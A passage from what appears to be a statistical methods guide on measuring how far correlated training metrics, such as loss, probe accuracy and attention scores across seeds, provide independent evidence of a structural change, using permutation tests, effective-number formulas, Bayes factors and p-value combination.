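A simple way to remove a trend is differencing, which means correlating the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the values themselves. If the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the researcher should also divide each change by the number of training steps it covers. A straight-line trend then becomes a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

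Metrics rarely improve at a constant rate during training. Suppose that two metrics each improve by 1 unit per checkpoint during the first tenth of training and then stop improving, and that each change also includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The changes in the two metrics still have a correlation of 0.9, because both metrics improve during the same checkpoints.

Harris tested a more careful version of this method, which predicts each value from the previous one and keeps only the prediction error. It still gave too many false positives, because the simulated signals drifted in ways the prediction didn't capture. Differencing can also hide real dependence, because it doubles the variance of independent measurement noise while removing much of the slow movement that the metrics share.

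With several seeds, a better way to remove the trend is to average each metric over the seeds at each checkpoint and subtract this average from each run. This leaves each run's difference from the average and removes any trend common to all the seeds, whatever its shape. But if a run does everything 2,000 steps early, all its metrics will be above average for a while. Comparing the timing of the jumps shows this kind of dependence more clearly.

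### Comparing jumps across seeds

For each run, the researcher records when each metric's jump begins and how large it is. Ten seeds give ten pairs of onset times and ten pairs of jump sizes for any two metrics. If probe accuracy and the attention score jump early in the same runs, their onset times correlate. A fixed delay between the two jumps doesn't affect this, because adding a constant to one metric's onset times doesn't change the correlation.

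A change in one metric can come long before a related change in another. In the two outlier runs of van der Wal and colleagues, weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs well before accuracy fell. Comparing the metrics at the same checkpoint could easily miss this.

Onset times are useful only if they vary between seeds. The stage changes that van der Wal and colleagues inferred from the weights are a good test of whether they do. The table gives the average step of each change and its standard deviation over seeds. The figures for the largest networks leave out the two outliers.

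| Weights | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
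| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller sizes, the onset time of the first change varied by less than the 1,000 steps between checkpoints. At 160 million weights it didn't vary at all, so its correlation with any other onset time is undefined. Studying an early jump would require saving checkpoints much more often. The onset times of later changes mostly varied by two or three checkpoints, which is enough for a rough comparison.

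Outliers cause the opposite problem. Suppose two metrics each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated over eight ordinary seeds. Training goes wrong in two other seeds, leaving both metrics 5 below their averages over the ordinary seeds. The correlation over all ten seeds is 0.83. This reflects a real effect, since failed training lowers both metrics, but it doesn't show that they move together in a normal run. The researcher should calculate the correlation with and without the failed seeds.

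A result from van der Wal and colleagues shows how much outliers and small samples can matter. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each of five stages and used the counts to predict its final accuracy. The $R^2$ was 0.99 for the largest networks, which include the two outliers, and 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03 for the smaller sizes. The five counts add up to the total number of checkpoints, so only four can vary freely. With ten seeds, four predictors unrelated to accuracy would give an average $R^2$ of 0.44, and even 0.75 isn't statistically significant.

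If the structural change happens in every run, a correlation across seeds measures the dependence between the metrics given that the change happened. In the earlier calculation, this dependence mattered far less than dependence under the rival explanation. To estimate dependence without the change, the researcher needs measurements from training in which the change doesn't happen.

One way to measure dependence between the metrics is to compare them during a quiet stretch of the same runs, well before or after the jump. If the probe accuracy and the attention score rise and fall together there, something other than the structural change is moving both. But ordinary fluctuations may not resemble a rare, large disturbance. Another option is to compare the metrics in a control run on data where the network can only memorize individual examples.

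### Pairing metrics from different runs

How similar would two curves be if they had only the common course of training behind them? To find out, the researcher can compare the loss from one seed with the probe accuracy from another. Harris calls the neuroscience version session permutation. Let $\rho(A_s, B_s)$ be any measure of association between metrics $A$ and $B$ in run $s$, such as their correlation. The test adds this up over the runs and compares the total with the totals from shuffled pairs:

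$$V = \sum_s \rho(A_s, B_s), \qquad V_\pi = \sum_s \rho(A_s, B_{\pi(s)})$$

Here $\pi$ is a reordering of the runs, so metric $A$ from run 1 might be paired with metric $B$ from run 4. The p-value is the share of reorderings, including the original order, whose total is at least as high as the original order's total. Harris recommends at least five runs. Five runs have 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008.

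Suppose the loss and the probe accuracy have an average correlation of −0.97 when they come from the same run and −0.96 when they come from different runs. Almost all of the correlation then comes from the course of training that all runs share. The test works with any measure of association, so it can also use the timing of jumps. If two metrics jump an average of 400 steps apart within a run and 500 steps apart across runs, little of that closeness is specific to a run. If they jump 3,000 steps apart across runs, something in each run is keeping the two jumps together.

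In Harris's simulations, session permutation did not produce excess false positives, and it detected the real relationships. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports a false-positive rate of about 5% in a similar check, also on simulated neurons. The rate was the same in that study for another method, which scrambles the timing of a signal's fluctuations. Harris found far too many false positives with this method, so its reliability seems to depend on the kind of signal.

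The method is easy to apply to training runs. All recordings must be cut to the same length, as *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes, but runs with the same checkpoints already match. Ten seeds can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but a random sample of 1,000 orders, the number used in that study, is enough.

A researcher should only exchange runs that have the same network size and training settings. If the researcher mixed the five network sizes studied by van der Wal and colleagues, the larger networks would tend to have both a lower loss and a higher probe accuracy, and the test would detect this difference in size.

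A significant result shows that two metrics are correlated within runs, but not why. Harris gives the example of a mouse whose behaviour and recording quality both get worse over successive sessions. A loss spike that damages several metrics in only one seed would also make them correlate. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* similarly argues that a permutation test can show that a neuron's activity follows a slowly changing variable, but that establishing what the activity represents is much harder.

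A negative result is also ambiguous if the metrics jump at the same step in every run. The learning-rate schedule could cause the shared timing, but so could a structural change that happens at the same point in every run. Shuffling the runs can't distinguish these causes, because every run has the same schedule.

For that problem, Harris prefers to randomise one of the series. For example, a researcher could randomly choose the step at which the learning rate drops, train the network, and measure how closely the drop lines up with a jump in the probe accuracy. The researcher then repeats the measurement on the same run for many other steps that the random draw could have produced. If the drop affects the metric, the real step should line up better than almost all of them. This method requires only one run, but the researcher has to plan it before training starts.

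Someone with a single finished run can use a shift test on a stretch without a trend. They take the middle part of one metric's curve and compare it with the other metric, first at the same checkpoints and then shifted by 1 to 19 checkpoints in either direction. If the unshifted comparison gives the strongest association of all 39, the result is significant at the 5% level. Harris shows that this test is safe if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. That rules out a stretch containing the jump.

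### How precise ten seeds can be

Treating each run as one observation avoids nonsense correlations, but it leaves very few observations. The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ runs comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting the two ends back with the tanh function gives the interval for the correlation. With ten seeds and an observed correlation of 0.6, it runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. The two metrics could be unrelated or nearly interchangeable. The table shows how slowly this improves:

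| Seeds | 95% interval if $r = 0.6$ | 95% interval if $r = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.27 to 0.80 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

The last column matters most for showing that two metrics are independent. The BERT comparison used 25 seeds and found no significant correlation between the attention score and grammar accuracy. With that many seeds, even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation of 0.4.

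To combine results from networks of five different sizes, a researcher can calculate the correlation separately at each size and then average the five transformed values. If all five correlations are 0.6, the interval for the average is 0.35 to 0.77. This method assumes that the two metrics are related in the same way at every size, which the researcher can check only roughly with ten seeds per size.

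Forked runs can provide many observations by continuing training from a checkpoint shortly before the jump, each with a different data order. Each fork might take a few per cent of the computation of a full run. But the forks share their initial weights and early training, so they only show how the metrics vary with the later data. They can't replace runs with new seeds if the jump depends on how the network started.

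Four metrics form six pairs. If none of the metrics are related and each pair is tested with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%, treating the six tests as independent. The uncertainty in each correlation also carries over into any calculation that uses all six to estimate how much evidence the metrics provide together.

### Rates of change and smoothed curves in practice

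Two recent studies of training metrics handled these problems very differently. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, trained small networks to classify pictures of clothing with correct labels, randomly shuffled labels, or labels reshuffled before every epoch. Five seeds per condition gave 15 networks, each with 22 checkpoints.

The main metric, total persistence, is computed by treating each neuron's incoming weights as a point in space. Points closer than some distance are connected, and as this distance increases, loops appear and disappear among the connections. Total persistence adds up the range of distances over which each loop lasts. Gogulapati divided the change in total persistence between checkpoints by the number of epochs, did the same for metrics such as the loss and the weight norm, and correlated these rates of change within each seed.

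Most of the correlations were modest. In the middle hidden layer of networks with correct labels, the rate of total persistence had a median correlation over seeds of −0.10 with that of the loss and 0.24 with that of the size of the weight updates. The strongest correlation was −0.57, with the weight norm, in networks whose labels kept changing. Gogulapati acknowledges that common trends or causes may remain, and doesn't treat any of these correlations as statistically significant.

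Raw curves from the same study show why differencing was worthwhile, since two metrics can move together closely even in a network that hasn't learned its task. Gogulapati calculated total persistence both from the original weights and after scaling each neuron's weights to the same length. In the middle layer, the two curves had a median rank correlation of 0.47 in the networks with correct labels and 0.94 in those with changing labels. The networks with changing labels finished at exactly 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes.

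Five seeds were too few for the main comparison. Total persistence was higher with correct labels than with either kind of shuffled label in all five seeds, but the test Gogulapati used can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs. Gogulapati also tested whether the topological metrics added information to the conventional ones by predicting the type of labels from the first five epochs. Predictions were right for 10 of the 15 networks using the conventional metrics, 9 using the topological metrics, and 9 using both. These results give no evidence that the topological metrics add information, but 15 networks are too few to rule it out.

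Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, used far more runs but correlated the curves themselves. They trained 200 networks at each of five sizes to recognise handwritten digits, with weights limited to two values. They measured the complexity of the weights with entropy, which depends on how often each small pattern of weights occurs, and with the block decomposition method, which also estimates the length of the shortest program that could generate each pattern.

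Before correlating either metric with the training loss, Sakabe and colleagues took logarithms, smoothed the curves and rescaled them. None of these steps removes the trend. Smoothing also reduces the number of independent points. If the original fluctuations are independent from one epoch to the next, smoothing both curves with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is two epochs cuts that number to about a fifth.

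Their control experiment is very informative. They trained a network of one size on random inputs with random labels, so that it could only memorise. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation with the training loss:

| Complexity metric | Handwritten digits | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Block decomposition method | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Entropy | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.76 to 0.80 |

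The block decomposition method's advantage over entropy disappears when the data has no structure, which supports Sakabe and colleagues' conclusion that the method responds to structure. But most of the correlation of 0.91 remained even with no structure to learn, so the size of the correlation is weak evidence that training compresses the regularities of the data into the weights. The control runs also lasted a fixed 15 epochs, while the others stopped when they no longer improved, which could account for part of the difference between the two sets of runs.

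The narrow intervals come from resampling the 200 runs, so they show that the average correlation would be similar in another 200 runs. A correlation caused by the common course of training would be just as repeatable, so the intervals don't rule it out. With so many runs, one could easily pair the loss of one network with the complexity of another and see how much of the 0.91 correlation remains.

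### Matching runs on one metric

Another way to look for dependence is to compare checkpoints from different runs that match on one metric and see whether they differ on others. If the loss determined everything else about a network, two checkpoints with the same loss should have the same probe accuracy and should change in much the same way with further training.

*Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) reports a test like this on thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. Wang matched checkpoints on loss, accuracy, training step and two other measures, separately and in combination, then compared what the networks could do later in training. Some matched networks developed different abilities, and Wang concludes that none of these metrics is enough to describe a network's state.

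That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The preprint has a single author and doesn't give the number of matched pairs, how closely they matched or how many diverged. Wang kept the diverging pairs as counterexamples, but counterexamples can't show how common divergence is. Some divergence is inevitable because measured values contain noise and the runs may see different data after the match.

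A better test would start with forks of a single checkpoint, which are identical on every metric, and measure how far they drift apart on a chosen outcome when only the later data order changes. If checkpoints from different runs with the same loss drift no further apart than these forks, the loss may capture most of what matters for that outcome. If they drift much further apart, the other metrics might explain the difference.

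## Calculating how much confidence each metric adds

After estimating how strongly the metrics depend on each other, a researcher can calculate how much confidence four simultaneous jumps add in total. This section uses one invented example.

For each metric, the researcher takes the change over the interval in question and divides it by the standard deviation that such changes have under the rival explanation. Changes in the direction that the structural change predicts count as positive, so a fall in the loss and a rise in the probe accuracy are both positive. Suppose that across runs in which the rival explanation is true, the average jump is zero and the jump sizes have these correlations:

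| | Loss | Output divergence | Probe accuracy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output divergence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Attention score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

### Three ways to count the metrics

The effective number of metrics is the number of independent metrics that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. Several formulas exist for calculating it, and they give different results because they measure different things.

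The design-effect formula comes from survey research. If $n$ metrics have a mean correlation of $r$, the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

In the example, the mean of the six correlations is 0.583, so the formula gives 1.45 independent metrics. The formula is based on how much noise remains after averaging. The average of $n$ independent metrics, each with variance 1, has variance $1/n$. A mean correlation of $r$ raises this to $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, so the average of the four metrics is as noisy as the average of 1.45 independent ones.

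The participation ratio measures how many directions the variation is spread over. It applies the formula for the effective rank to the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which give the variance of four uncorrelated combinations of the metrics. Here they are 2.80, 0.74, 0.36 and 0.10, so the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(2.80+0.74+0.36+0.10)^2}{2.80^2+0.74^2+0.36^2+0.10^2} = \frac{16}{8.54} = 1.87$$

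The participation ratio ignores the sign of a correlation. For two metrics, it is 1.6 whether their correlation is −0.5 or +0.5. The design-effect formula gives 4 for a correlation of −0.5, because the errors partly cancel in the average.

Nyholt's formula comes from genetics and estimates how many separate tests a researcher has carried out:

$$1+(n-1)\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{n}\right)$$

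Here $\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)$ is the variance of the eigenvalues, 1.51 in the example, and the result is 2.87. This number is useful if the researcher would announce a structural change when any one of the four metrics jumped. Each extra metric then adds another chance of a false alarm, so the researcher should lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/2.87, or about 0.017. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* uses an eigenvalue count in this way, treating four highly correlated blood measurements as 3.41 tests.

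Even formulas for this one purpose can give different results. In *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) applied four of them to 23 genetic variants in one gene and got 13, 15, 18 and 20 effective tests.

When four metrics all jump, the design-effect formula comes closest to measuring how strongly they confirm the change together. Using Nyholt's 2.87 instead would nearly double the apparent number of confirmations.

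### A low ceiling for similar sources

If every pair of metrics has the same correlation $r$, the effective number of independent metrics approaches $1/r$ as more are added, but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.583, the limit is 1.71, so a hundred further metrics of the same kind would add less than a third of an independent metric.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied this problem for sources such as expert forecasts and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates their formula, which is the same as the design-effect formula. Earlier studies it cites found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 among economic forecasts. Even at 0.82, no number of forecasters would be worth more than about 1.2 independent ones.

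Language models that grade other models' answers show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 on different sets of graded answers, which limit any number of judges to the worth of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent ones.

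Kohli's correlations are between the judges' errors, so they measure how much the judges agree once the right answer is known. Similarly, the correlations in the four-metric example come only from runs without the structural change.

The mean correlation can hide large differences between pairs, so Kohli also divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue, which gave 2.16. In the four-metric example, the same calculation gives 1.43, close to the 1.45 from the mean correlation. Neither number shows which metric contributes most.

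### Weighing the jumps

To weigh the metrics separately, the researcher also needs to say how far each one should move if the structural change happens. Suppose the jumps are Gaussian under both explanations, with the same correlations $R$. Their means are zero under the rival explanation and $m$ under the structural change. Clemen and Winkler (1986) justify using a Gaussian model with forecasts on the grounds that many small sources of error contribute to each forecast and that the model can easily represent the dependence that shared information creates.

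If $x$ is the list of observed jumps, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is

$$\ln(\text{Bayes factor}) = m^\top R^{-1}x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m^\top R^{-1}m$$

Here $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the correlation matrix, and $m^\top$ is $m$ written as a row. The result is in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose that the structural change should move every metric by 2 standard deviations. The formula then becomes

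$$0.48\,x_{\text{loss}} + 0.48\,x_{\text{divergence}} + 0.81\,x_{\text{probe}} + 1.29\,x_{\text{attention}} - 3.06$$

The attention score has the largest weight because it has the least in common with the other metrics.

If the change really happened, the average of $x$ is $m$, so the expected evidence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m^\top R^{-1}m$$

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that the expected log Bayes factor equals the KL divergence between what the two explanations predict. In the Gaussian case, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two averages are after allowing for correlated noise. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) uses this distance to explain why an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

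Adding the metrics one at a time gives:

| Metric added | Evidence added (nats) | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Output divergence | 0.11 | 2.11 | 4.00 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.29 | 2.39 | 6.00 |
| Attention score | 0.67 | 3.06 | 8.00 |

A total of 3.06 nats is a Bayes factor of about 21. A researcher who treated the metrics as independent would claim 8 nats, or a factor of almost 3,000.

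The loss alone gives 2 nats, so the four metrics together provide as much evidence as 1.53 independent metrics like the loss. This is slightly more than the 1.45 from the design-effect formula, which assumes equal weights, because the best weights are larger for the attention score.

The 3.06 nats are an average over runs in which the change happened, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 nats. In about 11% of those runs, the four metrics would favour the rival explanation. The researcher should therefore put the observed jumps into the formula. If the loss, divergence and probe accuracy each jump by 2 but the attention score stays flat, the evidence is only 0.48 nats, a factor of 1.6. Without the attention score, the other three metrics would have given 2.39 nats.

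The Gaussian model becomes unreliable for large jumps. If every expected and observed jump is 5 standard deviations, it gives 19 nats, or a factor of about 200 million. But the standard deviation comes from ordinary fluctuations, and rare disturbances could produce jumps this large far more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Reserving a probability of 0.01 for unlisted causes, as in the earlier calculation, limits the factor to 100, or 4.6 nats.

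### Evidence depends on the order

The output divergence added only 0.11 nats because the loss was counted first. If their order had been reversed, the divergence would have added 2.00 nats and the loss 0.11.

The increments follow from a simple prediction. Once the researcher knows the jump in the first metric, they can predict the jump in a second metric with correlation $r$ under each explanation. The two predictions differ by $m_2 - r\,m_1$, and the remaining noise has variance $1-r^2$. The second metric therefore adds

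$$\frac{(m_2 - r\,m_1)^2}{2(1-r^2)}$$

For the output divergence, this is $(2-1.8)^2/0.38 = 0.11$. Under the rival explanation, the jump in the loss already predicts a jump of 1.8 in the divergence, so the structural change adds only 0.2.

The order can change a metric's apparent value by a factor of about 100:

| Metric | Added first | Added last | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
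| Output divergence | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Probe accuracy | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Attention score | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.06 |

The total is 3.06 regardless of the order in which the metrics are added. The averages in the last column add up to this total, so they are a fair way to divide it among the metrics. The middle column is more useful for deciding which metrics to drop. Dropping either the loss or the output divergence alone would lose almost nothing, but dropping both would lose 0.21 nats.

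The researcher can use the same calculation to choose a fifth metric. A metric that has a correlation of 0.9 with the loss, and the same correlations as the loss with the other three metrics, would add 0.01 nats. One that has a correlation of 0.4 with all four would add 0.40 nats. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Hogarth from 1978, in which adding experts who lower the group's mean correlation was more valuable than adding the most accurate ones.

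A related quantity, conditional mutual information, measures how much a new metric reduces uncertainty about the change, on average, when the earlier metrics are already known. Let $S$ stand for whether the structural change happened. The information in all the metrics is then a sum of conditional terms:

$$I(S; X_1,\dots,X_n) = I(S;X_1) + I(S;X_2\mid X_1) + \dots + I(S;X_n\mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})$$

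With even odds at the start, the four terms in the example are about 0.34, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 nats, for a total of 0.44. The terms are much smaller than the expected log Bayes factors because settling a yes-or-no question with even odds takes only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that a log Bayes factor has no such limit and can keep growing after the researcher is practically certain.

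Neither quantity can fall when the researcher adds a metric. The Bayes factor fell in the earlier example with yes-or-no jumps because that calculation covered only the outcome in which every metric jumped. An average also includes the outcomes in which a metric stays flat.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also use the data-processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about the original question. All four metrics are calculated from checkpoints, so together they can't contain more information about the change than the checkpoints do. Smoothing a curve, taking its logarithm or combining two metrics into a third may make a jump easier to see, but doesn't add evidence.

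### A metric that should stay flat

A high correlation doesn't always make a metric redundant. Suppose a researcher suspects a change in how the network handles grammar and also measures the loss on tables of numbers, which the change shouldn't affect. Under the rival explanation, the same disturbances move both losses, with a correlation of 0.9.

By itself, the loss on the tables contains no information about the change, because its distribution is the same under both explanations. But if the researcher adds it to the ordinary loss, it contributes

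$$\frac{(0-0.9\times 2)^2}{2(1-0.9^2)} = \frac{3.24}{0.38} = 8.5 \text{ nats}$$

This is more than four independent metrics would contribute together, because the new metric cancels noise it shares with the ordinary loss. If the researcher subtracts 0.9 times the new metric's jump from the jump in the ordinary loss, the variance of the noise falls from 1 to 0.19, while the expected shift is still 2. The two losses together then give $4/0.38 = 10.5$ nats. A disturbance would almost certainly have moved both losses, so a jump in only one of them is strong evidence against a disturbance.

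This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the control metric adds 1.9 nats. If the correlation stays at 0.9 but the change is expected to move the control metric by half a standard deviation, the metric adds 4.4 nats. If the change is expected to move it by 1.8 standard deviations, it adds nothing, because the ordinary loss already predicts a jump of that size. The correlation also has to be the same with and without the change. A researcher should therefore check that the two losses move together during quiet parts of training, preferably on control runs as well.

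### Combining p-values

A researcher can estimate a p-value even when it is hard to predict how far a structural change should move a metric. The p-value is the probability of a jump at least as large as the observed one under the rival explanation, and the researcher can estimate it from how often jumps that large occur in quiet intervals.

The usual way to combine independent p-values is Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

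$$X^2 = -2\sum_i \ln p_i$$

For four p-values of 0.05, $X^2$ is 23.97. If the metrics are independent and the rival explanation is true, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which has mean 8 and variance 16. This gives a combined p-value of 0.002.

Brown's method uses the same sum but allows for dependence. Correlated metrics tend to have small p-values together, so $X^2$ varies more. With the correlations in the example, its mean is still 8 but its variance rises to about 42. Brown's method approximates the distribution of $X^2$ by a chi-squared distribution with 3.04 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 2.63. Dividing 23.97 by 2.63 gives 9.1, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.03.

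This calculation uses one-sided p-values, which count only jumps in the direction the structural change predicts. Two-sided p-values need a different covariance formula, and the result is then about 0.02. Cinar and Viechtbauer tested both formulas with two-sided p-values on simulated data for 30,910 genes. The two-sided formula gave the correct average false-positive rate of 5%, and the one-sided formula did worse.

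None of the four eigenvalue formulas tested for estimating an effective number of tests brought the average false-positive rate of Fisher's method close enough to 5%. The effective number 2.87 is therefore unsuitable for use in Fisher's method, though it may be suitable for correcting a significance threshold.

The Cauchy combination test is an alternative when the correlations can't be estimated well. *Combining p-values from various statistical methods for microbiome data* describes it as suitable for any pattern of dependence. The test converts each p-value into a number that can become extremely large when the p-value is small, then averages these numbers. Four p-values of 0.05 with equal weights give a combined p-value of exactly 0.05, so their agreement adds no confidence.

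A combined p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the rival explanation has a 3% chance of being true. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a jump of 1.64 standard deviations. If all four metrics jump by that amount, the Gaussian formula with expected shifts of 2 gives a Bayes factor of only about 7.

All these calculations assume that the researcher chose the metrics before seeing which ones jumped. If each of 20 independent metrics has a 10% chance of jumping, at least four will jump 13% of the time, whereas four metrics chosen in advance will all jump only 0.01% of the time. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn similarly about choosing the best of several analyses. If a false result looks convincing one time in 50, the best of 20 independent attempts will look convincing about one time in three. They recommend running the whole analysis, including the selection, on cases where the effect is known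 to be absent. For training metrics, this means computing all 20 on control runs, selecting jumps the same way, and counting how often at least four metrics jump together.

### One hidden state behind 14 metrics

Hu and colleagues dealt with dependent metrics by fitting one model to all of them. Their hidden Markov model assumes that training passes through a small number of states that the researcher can't observe. Each state has an average for each of the 14 weight metrics and a covariance matrix, which describes how the metrics vary together within that state. The model also estimates the probability of moving from one state to another.

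For each task, they trained 40 networks with different seeds and standardised the metrics. They fitted the model to 80% of the runs and used the other 20% to choose the number of states, with a score that penalises extra parameters. The model assigns each checkpoint to one state, so if all 14 metrics shift at once, this appears as one change of state instead of 14 confirmations. The covariance matrix allows for dependence between the metrics.

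To find out which metrics determined the state, Hu and colleagues calculated how much a slight change in each metric would change the log probability of the state. They averaged the absolute values over the runs and reported the three most influential metrics for each change of state.

If there are only two states and the metrics have the same correlations in both, this measure of influence is proportional to $R^{-1}m$, the weights in the Gaussian formula. In the four-metric example, the attention score would therefore rank first and the probe accuracy second, with the loss and the output divergence tied for last.

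A high rank doesn't mean that a metric changed much. In the example with two losses, the weights are 10.5 for the ordinary loss and −9.5 for the loss on tables, so a metric that shouldn't move has almost as much influence as the one that should. Something similar may have happened when Hu and colleagues removed two stabilising features from an image classifier. Of the three most influential metrics for the transition that fast-learning runs took, one fell by 2.12 standard deviations, but the other two fell by only 0.17 and 0.18.

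A change of hidden state doesn't always indicate a structural change. Hu and colleagues describe learning in their standard image classifiers as smooth, yet the hidden-state model still divided it into several states. A steady trend in the metrics can be enough to make the model assign a later part of training to a new state.

The states are more convincing if they predict something outside the 14 metrics. Hu and colleagues used the share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state to predict when its validation accuracy would pass a threshold. On modular addition, where runs took different paths through the states, the $R^2$ was 0.977. On the standard image classifiers it was 0.094 for one dataset and 0.049 for another, and neither was statistically significant. The image classifier runs all followed the same path, so the states could explain little of why some runs learned faster.

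### Correlations from a few runs

The calculations so far have treated the correlations as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. *Combining forecasts* (1990) makes the same point about the best formula for combining forecasts, which is optimal only if the forecasters' variances and covariances are known.

Estimation errors don't average out in the Gaussian formula. The formula inverts the correlation matrix, and this gives a large weight to any combination of metrics that happens to vary little in the available runs. With few runs, some combination nearly always looks quieter than it is. If the researcher estimates the variances and correlations from Gaussian jumps in control runs, and uses them to calculate the example's total of 3.06 nats, the results are:

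| Control runs | Average estimate (nats) | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.9 to 22 |
| 25 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 7.2 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 2.3 to 5.1 |

With ten runs, the average estimate is more than twice the true value, and this error favours the structural change. Multiplying the estimate by 4/9 removes the bias, but the range is still very wide. If there are at least as many metrics as runs, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

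Nearly identical metrics also make the weights unstable. Suppose two metrics have a correlation of 0.99 and an expected shift of 2 each. Both get a weight of 1.0. If the second shift is 2.1 instead, the weights become −4.0 and 6.0. In *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, Winkler and Clemen (1992) consider this instability an important reason weighted averages that try to account for dependence tend to perform poorly in practice. Removing metrics whose definitions are closely linked before estimating the correlations helps a lot.

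Another remedy is shrinkage, which replaces each estimated correlation with a value between the estimate and a simpler one. A common choice is to shrink all the correlations towards zero, but this is a bad default for counting confirmations because it treats the metrics as closer to independent. Halving the correlations in the example raises the total from 3.06 to 4.34 nats. Moving them halfway to their mean of 0.583 is much safer and gives 2.96 nats.

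For a metric that should stay flat, the cautious choice is instead to assume a lower correlation. Halving the correlation of 0.9 between the two losses reduces the control metric's contribution from 8.5 nats to 0.5. The contribution is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. With ten runs, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.98, over which the contribution ranges from 1.3 to 41 nats. Over the same interval, the output divergence contributes only 0.02 to 0.46 nats.

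The simplest option is to give every metric the same weight. In the example, this lowers the expected evidence by only 5%, from 3.06 to 2.91 nats, and the researcher no longer has to invert the matrix. With equal weights and ten control runs, the average estimate is 3.7 nats, and 95% of estimates fall between 1.4 and 9.7. Equal weights waste the information in a control metric, though, so the researcher should first subtract the shared noise, using a coefficient estimated from other runs.

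The result should be a range, because a single number would suggest too much precision. Kohli calculated such a range by repeatedly drawing 1,000 items with replacement from the original 1,000 and recalculating the effective number of judges each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.07 to 2.31. This range reflects uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of judges.

For training metrics, the researcher should resample whole runs and recalculate everything, because the checkpoints within a run depend on each other. This works poorly with ten runs, because a resample contains only about 6.5 different runs on average, and the inverse of its correlation matrix would be even less reliable than the original's. Equal weights are a better choice with so few runs, too.

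Resampling also leaves out the uncertainty about how far the metrics should move. To include it, the researcher can repeat the calculation over a range of plausible values. The table gives the expected evidence from four equally weighted metrics, in nats:

| Expected shift of each metric | Mean correlation 0.4 | Mean correlation 0.58 | Mean correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
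| 2 standard deviations | 3.64 | 2.91 | 2.35 |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 5.68 | 4.55 | 3.68 |

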